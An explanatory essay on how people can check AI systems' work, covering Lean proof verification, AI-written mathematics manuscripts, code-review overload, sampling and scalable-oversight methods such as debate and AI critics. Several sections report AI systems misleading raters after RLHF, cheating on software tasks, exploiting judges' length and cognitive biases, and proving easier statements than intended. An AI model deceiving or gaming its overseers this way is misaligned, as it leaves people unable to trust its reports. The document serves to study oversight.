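Few remedies address under-reliance, although it is the worse mistake when the system is clearly better than the expert. Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey tested one in *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018). People were much more willing to use an imperfect forecasting model if they could adjust its forecasts, even by a small amount. A hospital could similarly let a physician move the system's probability of cancer by a few points. She would have some say in the result, and a mistaken adjustment could do little damage. But the same limit would stop her from correcting a gross error, so she would need a separate way to report a broken-leg case, in which she knows a decisive fact that the system's estimate leaves out.

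### Feedback on outcomes

Feedback should be the most selective remedy, because it can teach people where a system is weak. Berger and colleagues found weak evidence that it helps, while Vinas and colleagues' physicians had feedback on all 60 patients and still believed the AI's labels. These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the feedback differed. In the studies with feedback that Berger and colleagues reviewed, participants learned the right answer after each case, whatever they had chosen. Vinas and colleagues' physicians learned only whether a patient recovered under the treatment they had picked. To work out whether the label was right, they had to compare recovery rates across dozens of patients.

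Ordinary medical practice is usually more like the second situation. Hospitals can provide the first kind of feedback by using past cases with settled diagnoses. *Do as AI say* suggests a practice phase in which physicians work through cases selected to show the system's strengths and weaknesses, but it doesn't specify how to design this phase. A physician could diagnose 200 old scans, see the system's answer and the biopsy result for each, and learn within days what might otherwise take years to learn.

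If a hospital fills the library with the system's most striking mistakes, physicians may come to distrust the system, just as people in the original aversion experiments came to distrust a model after watching it, even though it was better than they were. To prevent this, the hospital could include errors at the rate at which they occur and use a separate set of cases to teach physicians what those errors look like.

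## Checking work directly: proofs, tests and expert review

An expert who can check an AI system's answer herself does not have to defer to the system. If the system factors 8,051 as 83 × 97, anyone can confirm the result by multiplying, regardless of the system's record or how persuasive its explanation is. Finding the factors takes much longer than multiplying them. When checking is this much easier than producing, people can safely use work that they could not have done themselves.

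How easy it is to check a system's work can depend on the answer as well as the task. If the system gives factors of a number, the user can multiply them to check, but this check isn't available if the system reports that the number has no factors other than 1 and itself. A biopsy can confirm a cancer that the system flags, but a hospital may have to wait two years to learn whether a spot the system cleared was harmless. Confirming a reported fault is usually easier than confirming that a long piece of work has none.

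AI researchers call a task crisp if it has a clear test of success, and fuzzy if competent judges may disagree about whether an answer is good. Factoring a number is crisp, and so is proving a theorem if a computer can check the proof. Most work lies between the two. For example, tests settle some questions about software but not others. Research is fuzzier, because someone has to judge whether the evidence answers the question and whether the question was worth asking.

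### How a computer checks a proof

Mathematicians usually check a proof by reading it, which is slow and can go wrong. Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* describes OpenAI's attempts at First Proof, a set of ten research-level problems. After hearing from experts, the company thought at least five of its proofs were likely correct, but abandoned one it had been confident about.

Lean is a programming language in which people can write a proof precisely enough for a computer to check it. The author begins with the statement. For example, this line claims that x³ − x² − x + 1 is never negative when x is at least −1:

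`theorem p_nonneg (x : ℝ) (h : -1 ≤ x) : 0 ≤ x^3 - x^2 - x + 1`

The brackets introduce a real number x and the assumption, named h, that x is at least −1. The claim comes after the last colon.

Next, a person or an AI system writes the proof. The key fact is that the expression equals (x − 1)²(x + 1), and neither factor can be negative. Lean's automated procedures can handle the routine algebra. Lean then expands the proof into elementary steps and passes them to its kernel, a small program that checks every step against the rules of logic. The kernel rejects the proof if the AI or an automated procedure has made a mistake, so the user has to trust the kernel but not the AI.

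A person still has to confirm that the author has not bypassed the kernel's checks. Lean has a placeholder, `sorry`, that stands in for a missing proof, and it also lets authors add axioms, which the kernel accepts without proof. A user can quickly search for both. It is harder to confirm that the formal statement means what mathematicians intended. In Lean, for instance, 2 − 3 equals 0 if both are natural numbers, so a formula copied from a textbook can change meaning, and the kernel will still accept a valid proof of the unintended statement.

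Checking that a formal proof states the intended theorem is usually far less work than checking the proof itself. On 20 November 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, announced a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, a 167-year-old conjecture about prime numbers, found with the company's AI model Claude. Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* reports that the proof is 17 million lines of Lean, and that independent mathematicians announced the next day that several proof-checkers had found every step valid. It concludes that the proof could be wrong only if all the checkers had unnoticed bugs, but the statement at the top of the file could also differ from the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems* reported that nobody outside the team had yet confirmed that it matched. Researchers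 verified the solution the following Monday, according to 72news.ru's *FT* (2026). Alpöge admits that he does not fully understand the parts Claude worked out.

Five physicists did this kind of check for OpenAI's proof of part of the Yang-Mills problem, which concerns the mathematical foundations of particle physics. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that they confirmed that about a million lines of Lean corresponded to the problem. They did not claim to fully understand the 1,147-page written proof, but accepted the result by relying on Lean rather than the AI's word.

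### When the formal proof and the written proof differ

A Lean proof does not show that the written proof published with it is correct. Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen (2026), in *Navier-Stokes lost in translation*, demonstrate this with the polynomial above. They gave OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra a wrong proof and asked for the same argument in Lean. The wrong proof factored the polynomial as (x − 1)(x + 1)², which equals −1 at x = 0, where the polynomial equals 1. The model used the correct factors instead, and Lean accepted the result.

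They found similar mismatches in OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids flow. One written estimate requires control of four extra derivatives of a function, while the closest Lean version requires five and so proves something weaker. Another estimate has a different bound and argument in each version. Bastounis and colleagues do not claim that the written proof is wrong. According to Hindustan Times' *OpenAI's approach to mathematics does not add up* (2026), Hansen thinks the Lean code contains a solution, and OpenAI says its models may have found two distinct proofs. A mathematician can therefore have good reason to believe the theorem, but she should check any intermediate result from the paper separately before using it.

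Bastounis and colleagues also argue that translating mathematical prose faithfully into a formal language is, in general, harder than any problem a computer can solve. This result concerns all possible texts, so it does not stop people from checking the translation of one theorem, but it suggests that they cannot hand the job to software that is guaranteed to get it right.

### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

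On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts, mostly written by an unreleased model. They cover 372 groups of related results, which the company selected after giving the model roughly 4,000 problems (IBTimes Australia, *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*). In August, OpenAI had published ten results, all with Lean proofs (noze, *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*, 2026). Only about 42% of the main results in the October release had one (Infobae, *OpenAI publica 700 trabajos matemáticos de IA entre errores y cuestionamientos*, 2026), so readers had to judge the written argument for the rest.

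OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts the next day. Retraction Watch's *'Give this paper a good review'* reports that a sign error had invalidated an argument in one of them and a construction that the other two relied on. The company revised 14 more, some of them to repair proofs. It told reporters that it had found the problems in an internal audit, according to Fakti.bg's *OpenAI publishes 722 papers on 372 math problems*. The three withdrawals are 0.4% of the 722 manuscripts, but the true error rate could be much higher, because hardly anyone had yet had time to read them.

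One major result in the release was a claim that the Riemann zeta function has no zeros with real part greater than 7/8, a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis. On 19 October, Quanta Magazine's *AI Proved the Quasi-Riemann Hypothesis. What Happens Now?* (2026) reported that human experts had worked through the AI's proof of this "quasi-Riemann hypothesis", unlike other recent AI proofs.

Progress on the rest has been slow. Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London looked at 30 number theory manuscripts and found seven relevant, only one of which had a Lean proof, according to Infobae's *Un error obliga a OpenAI a retirar tres estudios matemáticos* (2026). Andrew Sutherland of MIT expects most of the results to be correct or fixable, but thinks some proofs contain errors, possibly serious ones. In Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026), a mathematician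 says a senior colleague tried to read a paper on one of his favourite problems and found it so unintelligible that, as a journal editor, he would have thrown it away. Checking a proof that is this difficult to read may be harder than finding a new one.

Some researchers are using results that have not been verified. The number theorist Dongryul Kim said that OpenAI's proof of a special case of the Hodge conjecture, a famous problem in geometry, had spared him several technical difficulties. But in late November 72news.ru, citing the *Financial Times*, reported that the proof had still not passed verification and that Kim did not know whether anyone understood it. Mathematicians can handle this because they often prove theorems that depend on an unproven hypothesis. If Kim states which of his results depend on OpenAI's proof, readers will know which ones to discard if it fails.

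Sutherland also wants OpenAI to publish the problems its model failed to solve, which would help readers see what is difficult for the model. To decide how far to trust a manuscript without a Lean proof, readers would also need to know how often the model presents an incorrect proof as correct.

### What software tests leave open

Programmers test software by running it on chosen inputs and comparing the output with what they expect. Suppose an AI system writes a function that counts every year divisible by 4 as a leap year. The function is right for every year from 1901 to 2099 but wrong for 2100, because a century year is a leap year only if it is divisible by 400. The function will pass its tests unless someone thinks to include a year like 2100.

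Testing every input is rarely possible. A function that takes two 32-bit whole numbers has about 18 billion billion possible input pairs, and a computer that tried a billion pairs a second would need almost 600 years. Programmers can instead write a formal proof that covers every input, but someone has to specify exactly what the program should do. Neither method shows whether other programmers can understand and change the code later.

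If tests leave too much unchecked, someone can read the code, but AI systems now write code faster than people can read it. An AI-assisted port of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, covered 535,496 lines in 11 days. At 300 lines an hour for eight hours a day, one reviewer would need about 223 working days to read that once. Reading it in 11 days would take about 20 full-time reviewers. A port is easier to test than a new program because the old version shows what the output should be. But comparing the two versions checks only the behaviour that someone thinks to test.

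The same problem arises in everyday work. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company set a goal of using AI to double engineers' productivity within a year. The measure was the number of merged pull requests, proposed changes that colleagues usually review before adding them to a program. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers from January 2024 to April 2026.

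| | Before the target | By April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Pull requests per active developer per month | 21.2 | 44.3 |
| Median lines changed per pull request | 35 | 61 |
| Share that a human reviewed | 89% | 68% |
| Share with a written comment from a human reviewer | about 39% | about 21% |
| Share that an automated tool reviewed | about 19% | about 84% |

Output per developer rose to 2.09 times its earlier level. Pull requests increased 3.1-fold and reviewers only 1.5-fold, so each reviewer had about twice as many pull requests to handle. The typical reviewer still commented on about three a month, but approved roughly twice as many as before without comment. A silent approval may mean that the reviewer read the code carefully and found nothing wrong, or that she barely looked at it.

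The available signs of quality did not get worse. Developers did not reverse a larger share of changes, and they were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues see this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but note that these measures miss many defects and do not show whether the code is easy to maintain. The company was also unusually favourable, with no limits on spending for AI tools, and its developers chose when to start using them. The researchers' main estimate of AI's own contribution is smaller, at 1.46 times the earlier output.

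Human review is also limited in many open-source projects. Duma, Wróblewski and colleagues (2026), in *These Aren't the Reviews You're Looking For*, found that most AI-generated pull requests on GitHub, a site for sharing code, received no review, and that AI agents did most of the reviewing that took place. *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most pull requests that people wrote with AI closed without an explicit review.

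The evidence from projects run by AI developers is more mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) reports that humans reviewed about 80% of pull requests that showed no sign of AI use, and that the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those that did. The gap disappeared when the data were weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few very active people account for it. Among "fleet operators", apparently people who run many agents at once, the rate fell below 30%. But it was only about 50% for the same group before such agents were in use, so AI does not fully explain their low rate.

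People who do review AI-written code don't seem to find it quicker to check. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. A study by He and colleagues found no difference in the number of rounds, but AI-written changes took about 20% longer to go from first human review to merge.

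### Research that only experts can judge

A research paper can pass every automatic check and still be bad research. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested an agent on the central questions of two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about controlling the personas that language models adopt, and the other was about detecting when the data given to a model for tables has changed in character. For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model and separate funds for computing. An author of each original paper then reviewed the agent's work as if for the conference.

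The agents did all the engineering. They ran hundreds of experiments, repaired crashing machines and supplied code to reproduce every result. But the authors scored the papers 2 and 1 out of 6 and rejected both. In the second project, the agent tried a few signals, found that none worked and concluded that no signal would. The reviewer, Viet Nguyen, called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Running the code again would not have exposed the mistake, because the numbers were right but did not support the conclusion.

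The agents also sent their drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the faults that the authors later raised. The agents' own reviewer never recommended acceptance, but the agents responded mainly by adding caveats and narrowing their claims. Kirgis and colleagues think AI systems may be better at judging research than at producing it. Two bad papers are not enough to show this, because a reviewer that rejected every paper would also have been right about both.

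The two rejections may not generalise, for several reasons. The human reviewers knew that an AI had written the papers, and they may have preferred their own approach to the question. Some of the lead researchers disclose that they are publicly sceptical that AI will soon improve itself without limit. A repeat of one project with GPT-5.6 Sol failed in similar ways, but the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model and plans to try newer models.

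Ordinary peer review would have been a weaker test. Kirgis and colleagues cite two years in which NeurIPS had separate committees judge the same papers. The committees disagreed on about a quarter of the decisions, and about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected in a second review. The original authors were better judges because they had spent months on the same question. But the method is hard to use on new research, because a laboratory that asks an AI system a question usually has no one who has already answered it.

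### When training rewards answers that look right

Developers often train language models by having people rate or compare answers, which makes the models more likely to give the kinds of answer the raters prefer. If the raters miss certain kinds of mistakes, a model can get higher ratings by making them.

Suppose a model can solve half of the questions in a set. Raters approve 90% of its right answers and 20% of its wrong ones, so 82% of the answers they approve are right. Training does not help the model solve the other half, but it makes the wrong answers more convincing, so raters now approve 85% of them. Only 51% of the approved answers are now right, even though the rise in overall approval from 55% to 87.5% looks like progress.

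Wen and colleagues demonstrated this effect in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (2024). Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard name for this kind of training. People had three to ten minutes to judge whether an answer about a long text, or a computer program, was correct. The researchers had not tried to make the models misleading, but training made them better at convincing people and no better at the tasks. The share of wrong answers that people accepted rose by 24 percentage points for the reading questions and 18 for the programs. The trained models invented or selected evidence for wrong answers, and wrote faulty programs that passed the tests people devised for them.

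The experiment used older models and judges who were short of time, so it doesn't show how large the effect is today. More recent evidence is mixed. GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on METR's software tasks, but when Kirgis and colleagues gave it a research question, it recorded its hypotheses in advance and reported a negative result instead of inventing a positive one. They also found no significant attempts by Opus 4.8 to deceive its reviewers. These were only a few runs, but they suggest that a model's honesty on one kind of task is weak evidence of its honesty on another.

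A formal checker such as Lean's kernel accepts a proof only if every step is valid, so an AI gains nothing by sounding convincing. But if the AI also writes the formal statement, it can succeed by proving something easier than the user wanted, so a person or some other independent check has to settle the statement first. When no formal checker exists, developers can give human judges more time or help from other AI systems, including AI critics and debates between models.

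### Checking a sample

If there is too much work to check, an expert can check a random sample. When a share *p* of the items contain an error, the chance that a sample of *n* contains at least one of them is

1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

As in the rule of three, if a proportion p of items are faulty, the chance that n items picked at random are all sound is (1 − p)ⁿ. Suppose 400 manuscripts have no formal proof and 20 of them, or 5%, contain a serious error. A mathematician who picks 14 at random has about a 51% chance of including at least one faulty manuscript. If she picks 59, the chance is about 95%. The formula slightly understates these chances because she never picks the same manuscript twice.

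She also has to notice the error when she reads it. If she notices only half of the errors she encounters, *p* in the formula falls from 5% to 2.5%, and her chance of finding at least one in 59 manuscripts drops to about 78%. She would have to read about 119 to get back to 95%. This is the main weakness of spot-checking a system that makes convincing mistakes, because a sample may seem clean only because the reader missed them.

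The sample also has to be random. Buzzard's 30 manuscripts came from his own field, so they indicate little about the error rate in geometry. Even a sample that reveals errors misses most of them. On average, her 59 manuscripts would include about three of the 20 faulty ones, and the other 17 would be among those she had not read.

Spot-checking is therefore most useful for deciding whether to rely on a whole batch. A hospital could use it to decide whether an AI system's reports can go out without review. A mathematician who needs a particular theorem should instead check the manuscript that proves it and any others that the proof depends on.

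## Using AI to help people judge stronger AI

A mathematician who reads an AI-written proof may miss the one line where it fails, but she may see the mistake at once if a second AI system points to that line. Researchers use the term scalable oversight for methods meant to help people judge answers they could not assess alone, including answers from a system more capable than they are.

People can use AI help in judging a stronger system at two stages. A physician can use it when deciding whether to accept an answer about a patient. A developer can use it earlier, to grade the practice answers a system learns from, hoping to make the finished system more accurate or honest. In the second case, the physician sees only the finished system's answer. The training may have made that answer more likely to be right, but she still has to judge it by the system's record.

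### Testing the help on people who do not know the answer

To measure whether the help works, researchers need questions that somebody can answer but the people being helped cannot answer alone. In 2021 Ajeya Cotra proposed using a system more capable than the non-experts who supervise it but less capable than the experts who grade the result, an approach that became known as sandwiching. For example, members of the public could diagnose written cases with a language model's help, and specialists could mark the diagnoses. If the public did as well as specialists, the same kind of help might later let specialists supervise a system better than themselves.

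Bowman, Hyun and colleagues (2022) ran an early experiment based on this idea in *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models*. People who could chat with an unreliable language model did substantially better than the model alone, and better than they did without it. Vaccaro and colleagues did not find this kind of synergy on average in their pooled experiments. Like most later studies, Bowman and colleagues used questions with known answers in place of live experts. With either method, researchers can test the help only where someone can grade the answers, and they have to assume that it will still work where nobody can.

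### How a debate works

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed having two equally capable AI systems argue in front of a human judge. Both systems answer the same question, then take turns making short statements up to a limit. The judge decides which system gave more true and useful information. One system wins only if the other loses, so each has a reason to expose the other's mistakes.

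Suppose the two systems, Alice and Bob, debate where the judge should go on holiday. Alice answers Alaska and Bob answers Bali. Bali sounds warmer, so the judge leans towards Bob. Alice points out that the judge's passport will not arrive in time. Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate should end when one side has nothing left to say that could change the judge's mind, not when she first feels sure, because she felt sure of Bali before Alice mentioned the passport. If Alice had switched to Hawaii halfway through, she would have lost, because she would have conceded that Bali was better than Alaska.

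A debate can be short because it follows a single line of argument and leaves out everything the two sides do not dispute. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a large change to a program. One system writes the code, and the other claims that a function returns a wrong value. They narrow their disagreement to one step, then to a software library that the step uses, and finally to which version of the library is installed. The judge can check the version without understanding the rest of the code.

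The proposal depends on the claim that it is harder to lie than to refute a lie. If that is true, each system does best by telling the truth as convincingly as it can. Irving and colleagues say that only experiments can show whether the claim holds in a particular setting.

Debate was intended mainly as a way to train AI systems. Once trained, a system can state its answer without a debate, so a physician who wanted grounds to trust a particular diagnosis would need someone to run a debate about it.

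### What debate can achieve in theory

Irving and colleagues also worked out how much debate could help a judge if everything went perfectly. Suppose Alice states how many prime numbers there are up to about a billion. The judge cannot count them, but she can add and can check whether a single number is prime. Alice has to give a separate count for each half of the range. If her total is wrong and the two counts add up to it, at least one of them is wrong, and Bob names it. Alice then splits that half again. After about 30 rounds only one number is left, and the judge checks whether it is prime. If Alice told the truth at the start, Bob cannot win.

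The general result concerns a judge limited to polynomial time, meaning calculations whose length grows manageably with the size of the problem. On her own, she can solve fairly easy problems, and she can check a system's solutions to some harder ones, such as factoring a large number. With enough rounds of debate, she can reach the right verdict on any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems a computer could solve with a manageable amount of memory, even if the computation would take longer than the age of the universe. PSPACE includes finding the best move in many board games.

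The proof assumes that both debaters have unlimited computing power and play perfectly, and that the judge always answers the simple final question correctly. Irving and colleagues describe the result as an analogy and do not expect real systems to reach this limit.

### Arguments that hide their flaw

With limited computing power, Bob may be unable to tell which part of an argument is wrong. Suppose Alice defends a false conclusion with 100 steps that all look right. Bob knows the conclusion is false, so at least one step must be wrong, but he cannot tell which. If there is one bad step and he picks a step to challenge at random, he has a 1% chance of finding it. Lying is then easier than refuting the lie, even when both debaters know the argument has a flaw. Beth Barnes described this as the obfuscated arguments problem in 2020, after it had arisen naturally in experiments.

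*Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* (2023) describes one way to avoid the problem, a protocol in which an honest debater can win with limited computing power. But as Brown-Cohen and colleagues point out, the debaters then have to write out the whole argument in enough detail for a person to judge any part of it. For a large program, they would have to document how and why every piece of the code works.

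Brown-Cohen and colleagues propose prover-estimator debate instead. Alice, the prover, breaks her claim into smaller claims. Bob, the estimator, states how likely each smaller claim is to be true, but does not have to find a flaw. Alice then picks one of his probabilities and says whether it is too high or too low, and the two repeat the process on that claim until they reach one a person can judge. If Alice's argument hides a flaw that neither of them can find, Bob can give low probabilities to many of her claims, and she cannot reliably show that any particular probability is too low. Brown-Cohen and colleagues prove that an honest Bob can win on average with about as much computing power as a dishonest Alice uses.

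The disadvantage is that some correct arguments also lose. A conclusion that needs 100 independent steps to hold is 90% likely if each step is 99.9% likely to be right, but only 37% likely if each step is 99% likely to be right. People can rarely judge a step that precisely, so the protocol rejects arguments that depend on such small differences. Alice has to find what Brown-Cohen and colleagues call a stable argument, such as a set of overlapping software tests that together support her claim even if a few of them are doubtful. She may be unable to find one for some true claims.

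So a user should not conclude that an answer is false because it lost a debate. She should also be careful with an answer that won, because the guarantee is an average over many questions and assumes well-trained debaters. An earlier version of the theorem had an error in its definition of stability, which three of the six authors found and fixed. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026) describes a newer protocol and treats prover-estimator debate as progress on the obfuscated arguments problem.

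### Experiments with judges who lacked information

In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues asked judges questions about science-fiction stories that the judges could not read. Two AI debaters had the full text and argued for different answers over three rounds. They could quote from the story, and a program marked which quotations were genuine. Other judges questioned a single AI "consultant", which argued for the right answer in half the cases and the wrong answer in the rest.

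| Help for the judge | Human judges right | AI judges right |
|---|---|---|
| None | 60% | 48% |
| One consultant | 78% | 54% |
| Debate | 88% | 76% |

In an earlier study, people with the full text answered 89% of similar questions correctly, so debate brought human judges close to the accuracy they could have reached by reading the stories. When the researchers selected more persuasive arguments, AI judges became more accurate in debates but less accurate with a consultant. This supports the claim that lying is harder than refuting a lie, at least for this task.

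The human judges' confidence also helped predict whether they were right. When Khan and colleagues excluded verdicts in which the judge was less than 75% confident, 65% of the questions remained, and the judges were right on 94% of those. A person who feels confident after reading such a debate therefore has some reason to trust the answer they chose.

The marked quotations probably helped the judges a great deal. Khan and colleagues note that without them, a debater could have invented a different story in which the wrong answer was correct. The debaters' only advantage over the judges was having the text, whereas a superior system may also reason better.

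Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024), in *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, tested AI judges on nine tasks, including mathematics, logic and questions about images. Debate was better than consultancy on all of them when the consultant had to argue for a randomly chosen answer, but this is a weak comparison because such a consultant argues for the wrong answer half the time. A more useful comparison is with the judge answering alone. Debate was better than this when the debaters had an article that the judge could not see, though judges did better still when they could read the article. On the other tasks, debate gave little or no benefit over the judge answering alone.

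A physician who has not read a patient's 400-page chart might therefore gain a lot from two systems that quote it to her. She may gain much less if she and the systems see the same scan and nothing else.

Kenton and colleagues also let the AI choose which answer to defend, which is closer to how people use such systems. A lone consultant convinced judges equally well whether it had chosen the right answer or the wrong one. In a debate, judges noticed wrong choices much more often, but they also rejected right ones somewhat more often. Whether debate improves accuracy therefore depends on how often the AI chooses the right answer.

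### Debate with stronger models

In *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) studied when debate helps an AI judge. One model solved a programming task or logic puzzle, a second model agreed or disagreed with the solution, and a weaker model judged whether the solution was right. Debate helped in three of five pairings of models. In those three, the share of wrong solutions that the judge accepted fell by 7 to 10 percentage points, while the share of right ones that it rejected stayed about the same.

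In the three successful pairings, the critic was better than the judge at telling right solutions from wrong ones, and the judge checked the critic's claims. In the other two, the critic was no better than the judge. The judges in those pairings also did much less checking once they had the critic's opinion, which they treated as testimony. Five pairings are too few to establish a rule, as Elasky and colleagues acknowledge, but the pattern makes sense, because an objection is most useful when it leads the judge to something she can confirm herself.

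*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports experiments in which 507 human judges chose between two statements about scientific or technological developments that few people know well. The researchers arranged for about half of the judges to begin with a false belief about the general topic. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6% among judges who read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and went from 51.3% to 48.8% among those who read a consultant's case.

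The improvement after debate was statistically significant, but more than half of it only brought people up to the 50% they would have achieved by guessing. The debate and consultancy groups each had fewer than 100 people, so the difference between their final scores could easily be due to chance. More confident judgments were again more likely to be right. In the combined debate and deliberation groups, 61% of all judgments after the debate were right, compared with 74% of those made with at least 75% confidence.

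Debate had mixed results with AI judges in the same study. When the researchers gave the judges no prior belief, debate raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.8% to 90.4%. Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, but the drop was not statistically significant. Developers who want to save money by replacing human judges with weaker models would therefore have to test each model first.

A debater could exploit biases in human judgment. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) asked 369 people to read a debate about a detective story and name the culprit. In most of the debates, one side used a rhetorical technique meant to exploit such a bias. On average, the techniques moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points towards the side that used them (95% confidence interval 2.9 to 14.2). The researchers applied them to both true and false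 accusations.

Liu and colleagues kept only those manipulated debates that had swayed at least one AI judge, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect. But training a system to win debates rewards whatever sways the judge, so it could produce more effective techniques than those in the study. AI systems can already out-persuade expert humans, which makes this more worrying.

### Critiques written by AI

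Most of the benefit of debate may come from the first objection, at least when the judge is an AI. When Elasky and colleagues removed the rebuttals and gave the judge only one answer and one critique, performance hardly changed. A single critique requires fewer resources than a debate and is easier to add to a physician's or programmer's normal work.

In *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (2022), people assessing AI-written answers found more flaws, both serious and minor, when they could read a model's critiques, and they took about as long as without them. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (2024), McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues trained models at OpenAI to criticise code. Evaluators preferred the models' critiques to human ones in 63% of cases involving naturally occurring errors in AI-written code. The models also found more bugs than the people OpenAI paid to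 review code.

The main failure of AI critics is that they report bugs that do not exist. A reader who believes such a report may break correct code, which raises *f* in the review condition. In the OpenAI study, people working with an AI critic found about as many bugs as the critic alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. The human reviewers improved on the stronger system's reports, probably because checking a reported bug is easier than finding one.

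A critique can give a user good grounds to reject an answer if she can confirm the flaw, but finding no confirmed flaw is weaker evidence for accepting one. Suppose 10 of 100 answers are wrong, and the critic finds a real flaw in seven of those 10. The user rejects those seven and correctly dismisses every imaginary flaw. Three of the remaining 93 answers are still wrong, so the error rate has fallen from 10% to about 3%. Running the same critic again may not help much, because it is likely to miss the same three.

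It is uncertain whether critics will keep up as systems improve. According to Elasky and colleagues, the 2022 study found that larger models were better critics but also wrote answers that were harder to criticise.

### Breaking a task into smaller pieces

Another approach is to divide a task until each piece is small enough for a person to judge. *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) describes two versions. In factored cognition, a person splits a hard task into subtasks that each take a manageable amount of time. In iterated amplification, developers automate human judgment on simple tasks, then use the resulting system to help people with harder ones.

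*Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback* (2021) applied the idea to whole books. A model summarised short sections, then combined those summaries into summaries of longer sections, until it had one for the book. A person could judge any step by comparing the summary with the short text it was based on. The project showed that developers can apply decomposition to a large, difficult task, although the researchers decided in advance how to divide the book.

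Small errors can accumulate. If a book has 50 sections and each summary is 99% likely to be faithful, the chance that all 50 are faithful is only about 61%. A summary can also omit a detail because nobody could have known it would matter. In a detective novel, a reasonable summary of chapter two may leave out a glove that identifies the murderer in chapter 30. A person checking each step would find no mistake, but the final summary would not explain how the detective solved the case.

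Decomposition can help a user trust a particular claim, because she can trace it back through the summaries to the original page. A physician could do the same with a summary of a long chart. But tracing only works for what the summary contains, so it would not reveal an allergy the system left out.

### Training a system against a critic

Developers can also use these methods during training, where the usual danger is that a system learns to give answers its judge will approve rather than correct ones. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) tested whether a critic could prevent this. They trained a Gemini model on mathematics problems and used a weaker Gemini model as the judge. The judge never saw the correct answers, so the researchers could compare its verdicts with them.

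Without a critic, the judge approved more and more solutions while their accuracy fell. With a critic trained to convince the judge that the solution was wrong, accuracy stayed near its peak for much longer. The peak was only slightly higher with the critic (74.7%) than without it (72.6%). A model trained directly on the correct answers reached 77.3%.

The critic also learned to exploit the judge's preference for length. In early runs it wrote longer and longer objections and won almost every time. The researchers had to limit critiques to 150 words, which stopped this but left less room to explain a subtle mistake. They also cite a similar experiment by Wells and colleagues, in which the system became more accurate but the critic still learned to win with spurious objections.

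Prover-verifier training addresses a different problem: a correct solution may be too hard to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) repeatedly trained a small "verifier" model to predict whether solutions were correct. They also trained a larger model to write solutions the verifier would accept, in two roles: a "helpful" prover wrote correct solutions, and a "sneaky" prover wrote wrong ones. As training went on, people with limited time became more accurate at checking the helpful prover's solutions. Such training might have helped the mathematicians who could not make sense of OpenAI's manuscripts.

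The same people became less accurate at checking the sneaky prover's solutions. The method makes the helpful prover's solutions easier to check, but a user who does not know which prover wrote a solution cannot treat clear writing as a sign that it is correct, and she still has to check the steps. Debate training gives her even less help in judging a single answer if she never sees a critique of it.

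### Learning from a weaker teacher

A strong system may also be able to learn from a judge who makes mistakes. Suppose a junior doctor labels 10,000 scans and gets 80% of them right. A system that merely copied her would be right 80% of the time. But a system that has already learned a lot about scans may be able to work out the task from her labels and then do better than she does. Burns and colleagues' *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) studies this by training strong models on labels from weaker ones.

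The usual measure is the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (strong model taught by the weak one − weak model) / (strong model taught with correct answers − weak model),

where each term is a level of accuracy. If the doctor is right on 80% of scans, the system she taught on 88%, and the same system taught with correct labels on 92%, the PGR is 8/12, or 67%. A PGR of zero means that the system did no better than its teacher, and 100% means that the teacher's mistakes cost it nothing.

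Researchers also use PGR for other methods. In the debate-training experiment, Kenton and colleagues used the model trained without a critic as the baseline, in place of the weak teacher. Debate gained 2.1 percentage points out of a possible 4.7, which gives a PGR of 45%. A high PGR can therefore correspond to a small improvement.

The kind of mistake the teacher makes matters more than the number of mistakes. The system can learn to ignore the junior doctor's errors if she mislabels scans at random because she is tired, but if she always calls a certain kind of tumour a scar, it may learn to do the same. *The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives limits on how well the strong model can do, and concludes that the weak model has to be accurate on new cases and well calibrated, and that too much training makes the strong model reproduce its teacher's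 errors. It also proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model improves on its teacher by at least as much as the two disagree.

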